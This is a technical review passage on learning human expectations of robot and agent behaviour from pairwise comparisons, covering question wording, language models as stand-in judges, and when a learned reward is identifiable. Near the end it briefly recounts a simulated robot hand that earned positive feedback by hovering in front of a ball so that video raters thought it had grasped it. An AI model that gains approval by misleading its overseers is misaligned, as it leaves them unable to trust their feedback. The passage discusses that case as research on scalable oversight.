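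This means a careless answer can add a lot to the loss. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even on very easy pairs, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random. Suppose the model gives a segment a 0.1% chance of being chosen and the user clicks on it by accident. The plain rule adds 6.9 to the loss, while the corrected rule adds 3.0. Gong and Zhang's formula has no such correction, but adding one is easy and seems sensible with paid online participants.

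A more awkward problem is that the rule assumes users' answers vary in proportion to their beliefs. Someone who thinks sand is six times as likely as ice might well answer "sand" every time, because it is clearly more expected. The fit would then push the two values further apart than the user's beliefs warrant.

Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips were equally good, which they recorded as half an answer for each, or that they couldn't compare them, in which case they dropped the pair. This distinction is worth keeping for expectations, because a user who answers "I have no idea what it would do" gives no information about $u_H$, unlike one who answers "equally expected". Recording "no idea" as a tie would teach the model an expectation that the user doesn't have.

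The segments in a pair should also have the same length and starting point. Each step multiplies in another probability, so length alone tends to make a segment come out as less expected. If one segment begins with the drone already far off course, the user may be reacting to how it got there, which the sum over the segment doesn't include.

### The learning loop

The agent collects answers while it is still learning the task. The supplement sets out the procedure as an algorithm:

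1. Start with an untrained policy, an untrained model of the true dynamics, an untrained $u_H$ and an empty store of data.
2. Let the agent act with its current policy, and store what happens.
3. Fit the model of the true dynamics to the stored data.
4. Pick a few pairs of segments from the store, ask the user which in each pair is more expected, and refit $u_H$ to the answers. Repeat this until the user has seen a set number of pairs.
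5. Once there is enough data for a batch, update the policy using the engineered reward combined with $u_H$.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The network for $u_H$ is small, with two hidden layers of 256 units. It takes a state and an action, and outputs the mean and the logarithm of the standard deviation of a reward. The program clips this reward to a fixed range and normalises it. Clipping also prevents any behaviour from getting an infinitely bad score. The network for the true dynamics has the same size and predicts the next state. For the policy, Gong and Zhang use Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses stored experience.

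Each refit of $u_H$ makes the rewards stored with reused experience out of date, so Gong and Zhang recompute them after each update. They take this technique from *PEBBLE* (2021), where it made learning considerably more efficient in its use of both experience and feedback. Existing answers stay the same, so recomputing takes none of the user's time. Christiano and colleagues instead chose policy-learning algorithms that cope well with a changing reward.

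In step 4, the program chooses which pairs to ask the user about. Gong and Zhang choose pairs by uncertainty and cite Christiano and colleagues, who trained several copies of the reward model on different random samples of the answers and picked the pairs on which the copies' predictions varied most. If three copies give a segment a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being chosen, the answers so far don't show which segment the user prefers, and another answer will help. If all three give it 50%, as they eventually should for "sand, gets stuck" against "ice, slips", the user has no clear preference, and asking again adds little information.

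Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation and found that in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) still measures uncertainty by the variance across an ensemble of ten models. Another reason for caution when learning expectations is that the pairs the models disagree on may show strange behaviour from early in training, about which a user may have no expectations. Including some randomly chosen pairs would guard against spending all of the user's time on these.

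People have limited time to give feedback, but comparisons use it fairly well. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. They found that comparing clips was nearly as fast as comparing single moments and much more informative.

### Wording the question

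Learning what users expect uses the same rule, loss and network as learning what they prefer, so only the wording of the question distinguishes them. The two are easy to confuse. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for learning from preferences, asks people which segment they prefer, then explains the symbol for "preferred" as meaning more consistent with human expectations.

Gong and Zhang's main paper and supplement describe the feedback in their driving study differently. According to the main paper, they asked people which segment was more expected and selected the pairs actively. According to the supplement, participants chose their "preferred" behaviour, and the researchers selected the pairs by hand. In the supplement, participants also seem to give this feedback under regular driving conditions, while in the main paper they give it after hearing that the day is sleety. If the question was about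 preference, the function learned from the answers is at least partly a model of what participants like.

The best evidence of how much wording can matter comes from a study of preferences, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). Participants learned the rules of a delivery game on a grid and then compared short paths. People can compare paths by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected along the way, which is what the softmax rule normally assumes. They can also compare them by *regret*, which measures how far the choices fell short of the best ones available. For example, a winning lottery ticket has a higher partial return than a losing one, but judged by regret, buying either was a mistake.

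The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had better immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift in the answers towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced a slight shift towards regret, which was not significant. Reward functions learned from answers to either reworded question led to near-optimal behaviour more often. Each group had only nine people, so these results are suggestive at best.

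A second experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, and it tested a new wording of the question. The researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with, hoping they would consider both the rewards so far and the prospects from where the path ended. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret, while the shift towards the intended rule was not significant. It is hard to predict from the wording alone how people will interpret a question, so a pilot study is worthwhile.

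None of these questions was about expectation. The closest was "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?", which made the shortlist for the regret question but lost a vote among the researchers.

The word "expected" can mean either *likely* or *required*. People who think most drivers won't signal still expect them to. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe the same ambiguity in "helpful", which one person may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. They point out that consistency checks can't detect it, since someone who always reads the word in the wrong sense will answer consistently. The way to find out is to ask a few people what they took the question to mean.

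A wording such as "The car is trying to avoid a collision and keep moving. Which of these clips would surprise you less?" avoids the sense of duty and states the goal, which the definition of explicability takes as known. This wording is a reasoned guess and needs testing. Asking separately which clip in the same pair the user prefers may also help. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed that a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it better norms. Users who can state their preference separately are probably less likely to let it affect their answer about expectation. Designers could also see from the pairs on which the two answers differ that users are distinguishing between the questions.

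Training users affects their answers more than rewording the question does, but it is riskier. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate partial return or regret and gave them feedback on practice pairs, their answers moved strongly towards the rule they had learned (p < 0.01 for both, with ten people per group). In a new game, only the training in partial return still affected answers. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game was too tiring. Closer agreement with the rule also did not always lead to better rewards. Those learned from the answers of people trained in partial return performed comparatively poorly in the original game, which the researchers attribute to a known difficulty in recovering a reward from partial returns.

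For explicability, the training should cover only what the question means. A practice pair might show a lift that always stops at every floor, which people who know it will expect but dislike. Giving users feedback on clips of the agent itself would tell them what the agent does, and the model would then learn expectations created by the training.

### What to tell users and whose answers to keep

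The same concern applies to what users are told about the conditions. If the person who will eventually watch the drone won't know about the wind, the people giving feedback shouldn't either, or their answers will describe the expectations of a better-informed observer. If the eventual user will know, the people giving feedback should be told in the same form. People can still draw the wrong conclusion from a fact they are told, as did the participants who trusted the brakes in sleet. That is fine, because the aim is to learn what people expect, including their mistakes.

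The clips can also change what participants expect. After watching a car slide on sleet twenty times, a participant may expect it to slide. Repeating a few of the first pairs at the end would reveal this drift. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items for a different reason, to find people who have no stable opinion and answer only because someone asked. They also recommend rewording some items and randomising the order. In two datasets of judgements about language model outputs, they found that inconsistency was systematic, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Expectations about a robot's route are presumably more stable than judgements about harm, but a user who has never thought about how drones fly in wind may well make up an answer. Since a changed answer can mean either drift or guesswork, it helps to repeat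 some pairs within minutes and others only at the end.

Attention checks that work for questions about preference can exclude attentive participants when the question is about what they expect. Gong and Zhang showed participants a collision, reasoning that nobody should ever prefer one, and excluded the one person out of 15 who failed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly removed anyone who preferred a path that ended in the worst possible outcome to one that didn't. But a participant who thinks that self-driving cars are hopeless on ice could honestly say that they expected the collision more than the other clip, and removing that person would make the learned model of users' expectations too optimistic. A safer check is to show an easy pair twice with the two sides swapped, or to ask about something the instructions plainly stated, such as the goal.

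Comprehension tests can cause a similar problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested whether participants understood the game, with questions such as what happens when the vehicle runs into a house. In their study of question wording, the filters together removed 33 of 60 people. This was reasonable because they needed participants who knew the true rules. In a study of explicability, someone who is wrong about how the agent moves is the kind of user the method is for, so a test should cover the goal and the question but not the dynamics.

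## Using a language model as the judge

At four seconds per answer, 1,000 comparisons would take a user more than an hour. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond to a written *prompt*, can answer that many questions cheaply and without getting tired. Some researchers have therefore tested whether such a model can judge, in the user's place, how a person would see a robot's behaviour.

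### Putting the behaviour into a prompt

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest that a robot could ask a language model, before carrying out a plan, whether the human observer would find the plan explicable. Answering this takes *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs to others and to recognise that these beliefs may differ from one's own.

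The prompts describe the robot, its goal, the plan and any limits on what the observer knows, then define explicability and end with a yes-or-no question. In one task, a rover must cross a 4×4 grid. According to the prompt, the observer expects it to go straight down and then right, and does not know that some cells are blocked. The rover instead goes right, down the last column and one step back. The model has to imagine being the observer and answer whether the plan is explicable, and the intended answer is no.

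The designers can use the language model's answer as a label for the plan. They could also describe two behaviours to the model, ask which would surprise the observer less, and fit a surrogate reward to the answers as they would with a user's comparisons.

Some of these prompts demand more of the model than others. The grid prompt already contains the expected route, so the model only has to detect that the rover took a different one. In another task, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arms and lower itself before it drives. The prompt leaves this requirement out, so the model has roughly the same information as a lay observer, unless it learned about Fetch in training. In a search and rescue task, the robot has to hand a medical kit to a commander who can only handle light ones. The nearer kit is heavy, so the robot brings the light one from across the hallway. The prompt gives the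 weights and adds that the observer doesn't know them, so the model has to ignore the weights to answer as the observer would.

The model's answer also depends on how the behaviour is described. "The drone curves smoothly towards its goal" and "the drone strays from the direct route" could describe the same flight, but they encourage different answers.

### The 2024 test of explicability judgements

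Verma and colleagues used five domains: Fetch, the grid, search and rescue, a robot that handles packages at a port, and a design task about which grid layout makes a robot's route easiest to expect. In each domain, they wrote one situation each for explicable, legible, predictable and *obfuscatory* behaviour. Obfuscatory behaviour hides the robot's goal by keeping several goals plausible. They gave the 20 situations to the autumn 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They also recruited 100 people online, 20 for each domain.

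GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on explicability with the unaltered prompts, and Verma and colleagues describe the first results overall as extremely positive. But each model answered only five explicability questions, one per domain, which is far too few to estimate its accuracy.

A more basic problem is that the researchers decided which answers were correct, and on explicability their participants mostly disagreed with them. The share who gave the intended answer was 30% for Fetch, 35% for search and rescue, 40% for the port, 55% for the design task and 60% for the grid. The average is 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The averages for the other three behaviour types were between 75% and 83%. Verma and colleagues conclude that people could answer the questions because average accuracy was at least 69% in every domain, but those averages combine explicability with the other three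 behaviour types.

In the Fetch task, 14 of the 20 participants found the plan explicable even though the robot tucked in its arms for no stated reason. Under the prompt's definition, a plan is inexplicable if some of its actions look unnecessary, but people may be more forgiving. A model that gave every intended answer would have disagreed with most participants in three of the five domains, so it would have failed as a stand-in user.

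Verma and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with the participants' using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. They found that GPT-4's answers were closer to the participants' than to the intended answers. This is mildly encouraging, but the test doesn't account for which answer belongs to which question, so it can't show that GPT-4 and the participants agreed about the same plans.

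They then altered the prompts in two ways. First, they added irrelevant details, such as a label on the robot saying "Not a Legible robot" that the observer could not read. GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four behaviour types. Second, they stated that the observer could not see the robot at all and added a third option, "can't say", which was now the correct answer. GPT-4 got one of the 20 situations right.

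In a test that covered only legibility, 20 people watched videos of the real Fetch robot and did much better. With the unreadable label, 85% gave the intended answer, compared with 90% without it. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% chose "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that accepts images failed on the blurred video. In three of four runs, it answered that the robot was not clearly visible but still called the plan legible.

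The researchers also gave GPT-4 the same prompts ten times, and it switched between yes and no. The result they emphasise comes from the highest randomness setting, where some switching is to be expected, and designers who wanted a stable judge would choose a lower one. The failure with the unseen robot is more worrying, because a judge of explicability must account for what the observer knows. However, these results are for 2023 models and are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

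### How surprising, desirable and intentional

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, reran three earlier user studies with language models in place of the human participants. In two of the original studies, people read short descriptions of behaviour, such as a robot nurse bringing a sick boy a big present, and rated how surprising, desirable and intentional it was. Surprise is close to the opposite of explicability, and the separate desirability rating helps distinguish what people expect from what they want.

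The researchers compared the models' ratings with people's average ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the behaviours in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last column shows how well GPT-4 predicted the difference in people's ratings when a robot rather than a human did something.

| Judgement | GPT-3.5, robot behaviour | GPT-4, robot behaviour | GPT-4, robot–human difference |
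|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Desirable | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Intentional | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

GPT-4's ratings of robot behaviour correlate highly with people's, and the correlations stayed about the same when the researchers reworded the descriptions to check that it hadn't memorised the answers. But the behaviours varied a great deal, from greeting restaurant guests to seizing a thief. Ranking such different behaviours is easier than judging which of two similar drone flights a watcher would expect.

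The results in the last column are more troubling for explicability. GPT-4 had almost no success in predicting when people would be more surprised by a robot's behaviour than by a human's, because it tended to give the behaviour the same score for both. This suggests that its answers reflected what people expect in general more than what they expect of robots.

GPT-4 also rated robot behaviour 1.3 points more desirable than people did, on a scale from −5 to 5, and called some behaviour very surprising when people found it only somewhat surprising. A constant bias matters less if the designers use the model to compare two behaviours, since adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change which is higher. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its agreement with people slightly worse. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that these ratings depend on intuition more than on logic.

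### Newer models, video and individual users

No published work appears to replicate the 2024 explicability test on newer models. Of the later studies on related questions, the closest is *Few-Shot Inference of Human Perceptions of Robot Performance in Social Navigation Scenarios* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2025). In this study, a robot led passers-by at a university to a goal marked on the floor. Sometimes it drove there efficiently, and at other times it spun on the spot or went the wrong way. It stopped occasionally so that people could rate how competent and surprising it had been and how clear its intentions were. The dataset has 404 episodes from 69 people.

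The researchers gave language models the last eight seconds before each rating as lists of coordinates for the robot, the person and anyone nearby, which avoids loaded descriptions. The prompt also included a few rated episodes as examples. The models matched or beat conventional learning methods while using at most a tenth as many rated episodes, and examples from the same person improved accuracy further. This is good evidence that a judge can adapt to one user. But a robot that spins on the spot looks odd to almost anyone, and the researchers made the task easier by dropping neutral ratings and reducing the rest to yes or no. The study therefore doesn't show whether a few examples can convey one person's mistaken idea of how a robot works.

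In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, read transcripts of 25 older adults talking with a social robot and estimated how each person had felt. Their estimates of enjoyment agreed fairly well with people's own reports, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.72. For comfort, the correlations were between −0.44 and −0.67, so the models tended to rate people as more comfortable the stranger they had found the conversation. People who found it strange often expressed this as curiosity, which the models seem to have interpreted as engagement. Each model gave very similar ratings when asked again, so a judge can be consistent and still wrong. The study measured strangeness with a single questionnaire item about talking to a robot, and finding that strange is not the same as being surprised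 by what a robot does.

Using video would spare designers from describing the behaviour in writing, but the results so far are poor. In the third study that Wachowiak and colleagues reran, on how a robot should communicate, GPT-4's average correlation with people fell from 0.82 with written descriptions to 0.57 with video frames. GPT-4 described only half of the videos correctly. When a robot took an inefficient path, GPT-4's description included the robot's arrival but omitted the detour, which a judge of explicability needs to detect.

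Newer video tests measure other things. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports that a model correctly described people's behaviour in 65 of 108 clips selected using those people's gaze. In *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, Weiner and Korpan (2026) tested whether a Google model specialised for robotics could tell if a robot had made a social error, shown social competence or done neither. The model was right 29.6% of the time from a transcript and 31.1% with a still frame added, both below the one third expected from random guessing. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) includes models as recent as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, but it tests whether behaviour is appropriate, which is closer to what people want than to what they expect.

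### Whose expectations the model supplies

A language model is trained on a lot of text about what people find normal, so it may well predict what a typical person expects. The correlations for surprise support this, since they are with averages over many people. But a language model may miss an individual user's false beliefs. Most of Gong and Zhang's participants expected braking to work well in sleet. A language model might take into account that sleet is slippery and judge that hard braking would look unexpected. An agent trained on that answer would meet the expectations of a driver better informed than those participants.

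The designers can write the user's belief into the prompt: "The observer thinks that the brakes work normally." But then they must already know what the user believes, and the prompt is in effect a model of the user in ordinary language. This is much easier to write than a planning model with actions and costs, though the designers rely on the language model to work out what follows from the belief.

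Asking a model to play the user from a description does not replace finding out what the user believes. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating them accurately. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated answers also depend on the assigned persona, the wording, the order of the options and the response format. When asking a model to compare two behaviours, designers should at least ask twice, swapping the order the second time, and drop the pair or pass it to a user if the model picks a different behaviour.

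### Saving the user's time

The strongest argument for using a language model as the judge is that designers can then ask users only the questions that need a human answer. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) makes a similar argument in digital health, where simulated responses could help test or pretrain algorithms before real people use them. Designers need to check the model against some human answers before relying on it.

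For explicability, the model could screen pairs of behaviours before the user sees them. If it rates a direct flight as more expected than a series of loops with high confidence, the user's answer would probably add little. But screening by confidence alone is risky. Suppose the model has information about the wind and confidently rates a smooth curve as more expected than the zigzag. The user would disagree, but would never be shown that pair. Including some randomly chosen pairs would help to reveal such mistakes.

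The designers could also use the model's answers to give the surrogate reward a starting point. If the model answers 1,000 comparisons and the user answers 50, fitting them all together would let the model outvote the user by 20 to 1. One remedy is to give the model's answers a small weight $w$ in the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\text{user}} \ell_i + w \sum_{\text{model}} \ell_j,$$

where $\ell$ is what each answer adds to the cross-entropy loss. With $w = 0.01$, the model's 1,000 answers count as much as 10 of the user's. None of the studies above trained an agent this way, so the right weight is an open question. A sensible way to choose it is to hold back some of the user's answers and see which weight predicts them best. If that turns out to be zero, the model's answers are not helping with this user.

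## When the learned model matches the user's own

A learned reward can match the user in three senses. In the weakest sense, it predicts the user's answers to new comparisons. In a stricter sense, it equals $u_H$, the sum of the logarithms of the believed dynamics and the expected policy. In the most ambitious sense, designers can recover the user's beliefs about the dynamics and the user's reward as two separate functions. If users follow the softmax choice rule, a function equal to $u_H$ also predicts their answers. But a function that predicts their answers can differ from $u_H$ in ways that change what the agent does.

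### What the uniqueness proof assumes

Gong and Zhang claim in Proposition 1 that exactly one reward function makes the softmax distribution over trajectories match the distribution the user expects. The sum of the two logarithms is such a function as long as the user gives nonzero probability to everything the agent might do, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Uniqueness takes more work. If the two distributions match, the total rewards must agree up to a constant:

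$$\sum_t u_H(s_t, a_t) = \sum_t \big[\log T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \log \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + C.$$

Gong and Zhang apply this to trajectories of a single step, which fixes the reward of each step up to $C$. A two-step trajectory would then be off by $2C$, but the equation allows only $C$, so $C$ must be 0.

The argument works only if $C$ is the same for trajectories of every length. That is reasonable if they all belong to one distribution, for example because an episode ends whenever the agent reaches the goal. But if every trajectory has five steps, adding 1 to the reward of each step raises every total by 5 and leaves the distribution unchanged. The argument also depends on the one-step trajectories. Without them, one could add a point when the agent enters the sandy road and subtract it when the agent leaves, without changing the total for any complete route.

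Gong and Zhang don't claim that their program finds this unique function, because that could require an infeasible optimisation over all pairs of trajectories. The proposition is also about a distribution in the user's mind, but the program only has the user's answers.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what an unlimited number of such answers can reveal. They study preferences between fragments (pieces of a trajectory) rather than expectations. The mathematics is the same for both, except that they discount later rewards within a fragment and Gong and Zhang's choice rule does not.

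| Unlimited answers about | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Fragments of any length, with softmax noise | Rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Complete trajectories from the start, with softmax noise | Rewards for steps the agent can never reach, and *potential shaping* |
| Fragments of any length, without noise | Rewards for steps that cannot happen, and at least the scale of the rest |

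Potential shaping generalises the trick with the sandy road. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so a learned reward that differs from $u_H$ only by potential shaping is wrong but harmless in the task it was trained on.

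The proof of the result in the top row, which seems to favour Gong and Zhang, compares a one-step fragment with an empty one. If the step has reward $r$, the user picks it over the empty fragment with probability $e^r/(1+e^r)$, which determines $r$. It makes some sense to ask users whether they would prefer the step or nothing, but hardly any to ask which they expect. An empty fragment has probability 1, so a user who is certain that the drone will fly straight should choose "flies straight" over "nothing" only half the time, which no real person would do.

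Skalse and colleagues do not establish what happens when fragments have a minimum and maximum length. This is usually the case for explicability, where users compare short clips of equal length, so it is worth working out from the choice rule which errors these comparisons can't correct.

### Outcomes the learned function can't tell apart

Because Gong and Zhang's network never receives the next state, it can equal $u_H$ only if every action has one certain outcome.

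For choosing a policy, though, an average is enough. The KL score averages over what the agent really does, so the agent only needs

$$\bar u(s,a) = \log \pi_H(a \mid s) + \sum_{s'} T_A(s' \mid s,a)\, \log T_H(s' \mid s,a).$$

In the ice-and-sand example, sand really works 20% of the time and ice 95%. Taking the sand is therefore worth 0.2 × (−0.33) + 0.8 × (−2.53) = −2.09, and taking the ice is worth −2.14. With these two numbers and the true dynamics, the agent can find the best available policy, which takes the sand 59% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that changing a reward without changing its average over next states does not affect the standard kinds of policy they study, as long as the dynamics stay the same.

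But fitting the network to users' answers doesn't quite produce this average. Suppose the program pairs one-step clips of the sand with one-step clips of the ice, drawn at random from the agent's actual behaviour. Most of the sand clips show the agent getting stuck, so this user calls the sand clip more expected in 49.6% of the pairs. The network would then learn that the sand is worth 0.02 less than the ice, when the correct answer is 0.05 more. The error is tiny here, but it won't be in every task, because the softmax rule averages probabilities and the KL score averages logarithms.

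The average also goes out of date when the dynamics change. If rain packed the sand so that it worked 90% of the time, the correct value of taking it would rise from −2.09 to −0.55, even though the user's expectations had not changed. Skalse and colleagues show that two rewards with the same averages under one set of dynamics can have completely different averages wherever the dynamics differ. This is a concern for Gong and Zhang's driving study if, as their supplement suggests, people gave feedback on regular driving and the agent then drove in sleet.

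A simple remedy is to give the network the next state as a third input. The agent already estimates the true dynamics, so it can compute the average itself and update it when the weather changes, without asking the user anything new.

### A constant on every step

If both clips in a pair have 20 steps, adding 0.5 to the reward of every step raises both totals by 10. The predicted answer stays the same, so no number of such pairs can reveal the error.

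Whether the added constant matters depends on how episodes end. If they all have the same length, every policy gains the same amount, so the constant is harmless. In a task that never ends and discounts later rewards, the constant is a special case of potential shaping, as Skalse and colleagues point out, and is also harmless. But the potential must be zero at terminal states, so this result does not apply when the agent can end the episode by reaching a goal. In the ice-and-sand task, each step costs the agent 1 point. If explicability has a weight of 2, an extra 0.5 per step cancels that cost, and a larger constant rewards the agent for delaying its arrival. A negative constant makes it hurry more than it should.

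Normalising the learned rewards can introduce this error. In a task with discrete outcomes, $u_H$ is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above 0. Centring the rewards on zero, as is common, gives many steps a positive value, which favours longer routes.

In continuous tasks such as the drone's, $T_H$ is a probability density, so its value depends on the units. Measuring a two-dimensional position in centimetres instead of metres lowers $u_H$ by 9.2 at every step. This doesn't affect the exact KL score, because the logarithm of the true dynamics shifts by the same amount. But a learned reward on an arbitrary scale has no matching term to cancel the shift.

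Pairs of unequal length would determine the constant in theory, but people are unlikely to find a clip less expected just because it is longer. A better check uses the fact that the probabilities behind $u_H$ must add up to 1 at every decision. Those in the ice-and-sand table do, since 0.72 + 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 1. If 0.5 were added to each value of $u_H$, the total would be 1.65, and the designers could correct the values by subtracting ln 1.65 = 0.5 from each. This check works only if the network takes the next state as an input. Without that input, it would wrongly reject the two averages, −2.09 and −2.14, because their exponentials add up to 0.24.

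A related problem arises when both clips start in the same state and last only one step. The program could then add a different constant at every state without changing any predicted answer, and the agent would seek out states with a high constant for no reason. Longer clips that pass through different states remove most of this freedom.

### How decisively users answer

The user in the example picks "sand, arrives" over "ice, arrives" 86% of the time. Another user might hold the same beliefs but answer more decisively and pick it 97% of the time. If the second user is more decisive to the same degree on every pair, the program learns differences that are exactly twice as large.

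Skalse and colleagues multiply the rewards in the choice rule by a factor $\beta$, which is larger for users who answer more consistently. Gong and Zhang in effect set $\beta$ to 1. The answers depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the rewards, so they can't be used to tell whether a user has firm expectations or answers consistently even with weak ones.

Checking that the probabilities add up to 1 doesn't settle this in the example. If the program doubles the four values and then adds 0.61 to each, the probabilities still add up to 1. The new values are correct for a different user, who thinks there is a 95% chance that the agent takes the sand and arrives. In a task with many decisions, the check can sometimes reveal a wrong scale, because the same factor and constant must make the probabilities add up to 1 at every decision.

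The scale affects behaviour. If both roads worked as the user believes, an agent that maximised only explicability would take the sand 80% of the time with the correct values and 96% of the time with the doubled ones. When the agent also has a task reward, designers can partly offset the error with a smaller reconciliation weight. But the same weight then has different effects for different users, and those who answer most decisively have the most influence.

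Perfectly consistent answers are even less informative, because they show only which outcome the user expects more. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than noiseless ones, because the rate of apparent mistakes shows how close two options are. They warn that this result relies "very heavily" on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

One practical way to set the scale is to ask the user for a few numbers, for example "Out of ten trips, on how many would you expect it to take the sand?" If the user says eight and the learned model implies nearly ten, the learned differences are probably too large. This is only a rough correction, because people are not especially good at giving probabilities. Nobody seems to have tried it for explicability.

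### Behaviour that users never saw

The answers also constrain the learned reward only for steps that occur in the clips. If no clip shows the agent on the ice, the value the network gives the icy road comes from how the network generalises, not from the user. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories don't constrain the reward for steps the agent can't reach. With a few hundred answers, the reward is also undetermined for many steps that the agent could reach but rarely does.

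This is awkward because the clips come from the agent's own behaviour. In the example, the user thinks the agent will most likely take the sand and arrive. But sand works only 20% of the time, so the data will contain few successful crossings.

The learning loop also makes overestimates easier to correct than underestimates. If the learned value of a road is too high, the agent takes that road more often, producing more clips that give the user a chance to correct the mistake. If the value is too low, the agent avoids the road and stops producing new clips of it. Gong and Zhang's program keeps its old data, so it can still use clips from early in training, when the agent tried more things. But those clips may show clumsy driving on the sand, which is not what the user needs to judge.

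Designers could instead show users simulated clips of behaviour that the agent rarely or never produces. A clip used to learn users' expectations doesn't have to show something the agent can really do, as long as the user thinks the agent might do it.

### Why beliefs and reward stay entangled

Even a perfect copy of $u_H$ would not reveal the user's reward. It would reveal the policy that the user expects, but many different rewards lead to the same policy. With the next state as an input, it would also reveal the dynamics the user believes in. In the table, the sand has a total probability of 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8, of which 0.72 is arrival, so the user must think that the sand works 0.72 / 0.8 = 90% of the time.

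For instance, one user might assign a value of 10 to arriving and 0 to getting stuck. Another might assign 9 to both, perhaps because they only care that the agent tried the sandy road. Both users think the sand works 90% of the time, so they both expect taking it to be worth 9 on average. If they also feel the same about the ice, they will have identical expectations and give identical answers about them. But the real sand works 20% of the time, so taking it is actually worth 2 to the first user and 9 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a noisily rational policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes that preserve the average reward over next states, in this case the next states the user believes in.

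We can infer even less about a user's beliefs from the function that Gong and Zhang actually learn, because it has only one value for each state and action. Suppose someone expects the agent to take the ice 75% of the time, and thinks the sand works half the time and the ice only 14% of the time. Averaged over the real outcomes, this person's values are −2.08 for the sand and −2.16 for the ice. The original user expects the agent to take the sand 80% of the time, yet has almost the same values, −2.09 and −2.14. An agent can treat both people alike and do nearly as well as possible on the KL score. Anyone who inferred their beliefs from the learned function would be badly wrong about at least one of the two people.

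The ice-and-sand task also shows how a program that assumes the user has the dynamics right can infer the opposite of what the user prefers, a result that Gong and Zhang cite from their earlier paper *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (2020). The user wants the agent to arrive and chooses sand, believing that sand works 90% of the time and ice 60%. The true figures are 20% for sand and 95% for ice. If the program assumes the user knows this, the user appears to have deliberately chosen the road where the agent usually gets stuck. When only arrival matters, the natural conclusion is that the user prefers the agent not to arrive.

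To separate beliefs from reward, the program needs answers that depend on only one of them. There are at least two ways to get these:

- Designers can ask users to compare different outcomes of the same action, so that the expected policy cancels out. The question that Gong and Zhang asked about braking in sleet was of this kind, but they used the answers only to confirm a bias and collected separate comparisons for training.
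- Designers can set a practice task and announce the reward. If arriving is worth 10 points and everything else is worth nothing, a user who chooses the sand must think it more reliable. Once the beliefs are known, choices in other tasks reveal something about the user's own reward. This assumes that people accept the announced points and plan sensibly with them.

Gong and Zhang would rather learn beliefs and reward jointly than one after the other, as *Where Do You Think You're Going?* does, but they call joint learning impractical, and even a small task shows why. Dividing the 7×7 map into 49 cells with four moves each would give 196 reward values, one for each state and action. The believed dynamics would have 9,604 probabilities, although most would be close to zero because each move only reaches a neighbouring cell. Joint learning is probably worthwhile only if the agent also has to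 explain itself.

### When users misjudge what happened

The mistakes discussed so far have been about how the agent works, but users can also be mistaken about what it has just done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from a well-known case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and they gave positive feedback. If the program accounted for their belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it could credit the feedback to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the camera.

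Earlier work, including Lang's own, described such beliefs as probability distributions over whole sequences of states. Lang and Forré now think it unrealistic that people form these distributions, and assume instead that people think in *features*, higher-level properties such as "grasped the ball". The same doubt applies to Gong and Zhang's proposition, since they assume that the user has a probability for every trajectory. If users have no such distribution, there is no true $u_H$ for a learned reward to equal, and the reward can match the user only in the sense of predicting their answers.

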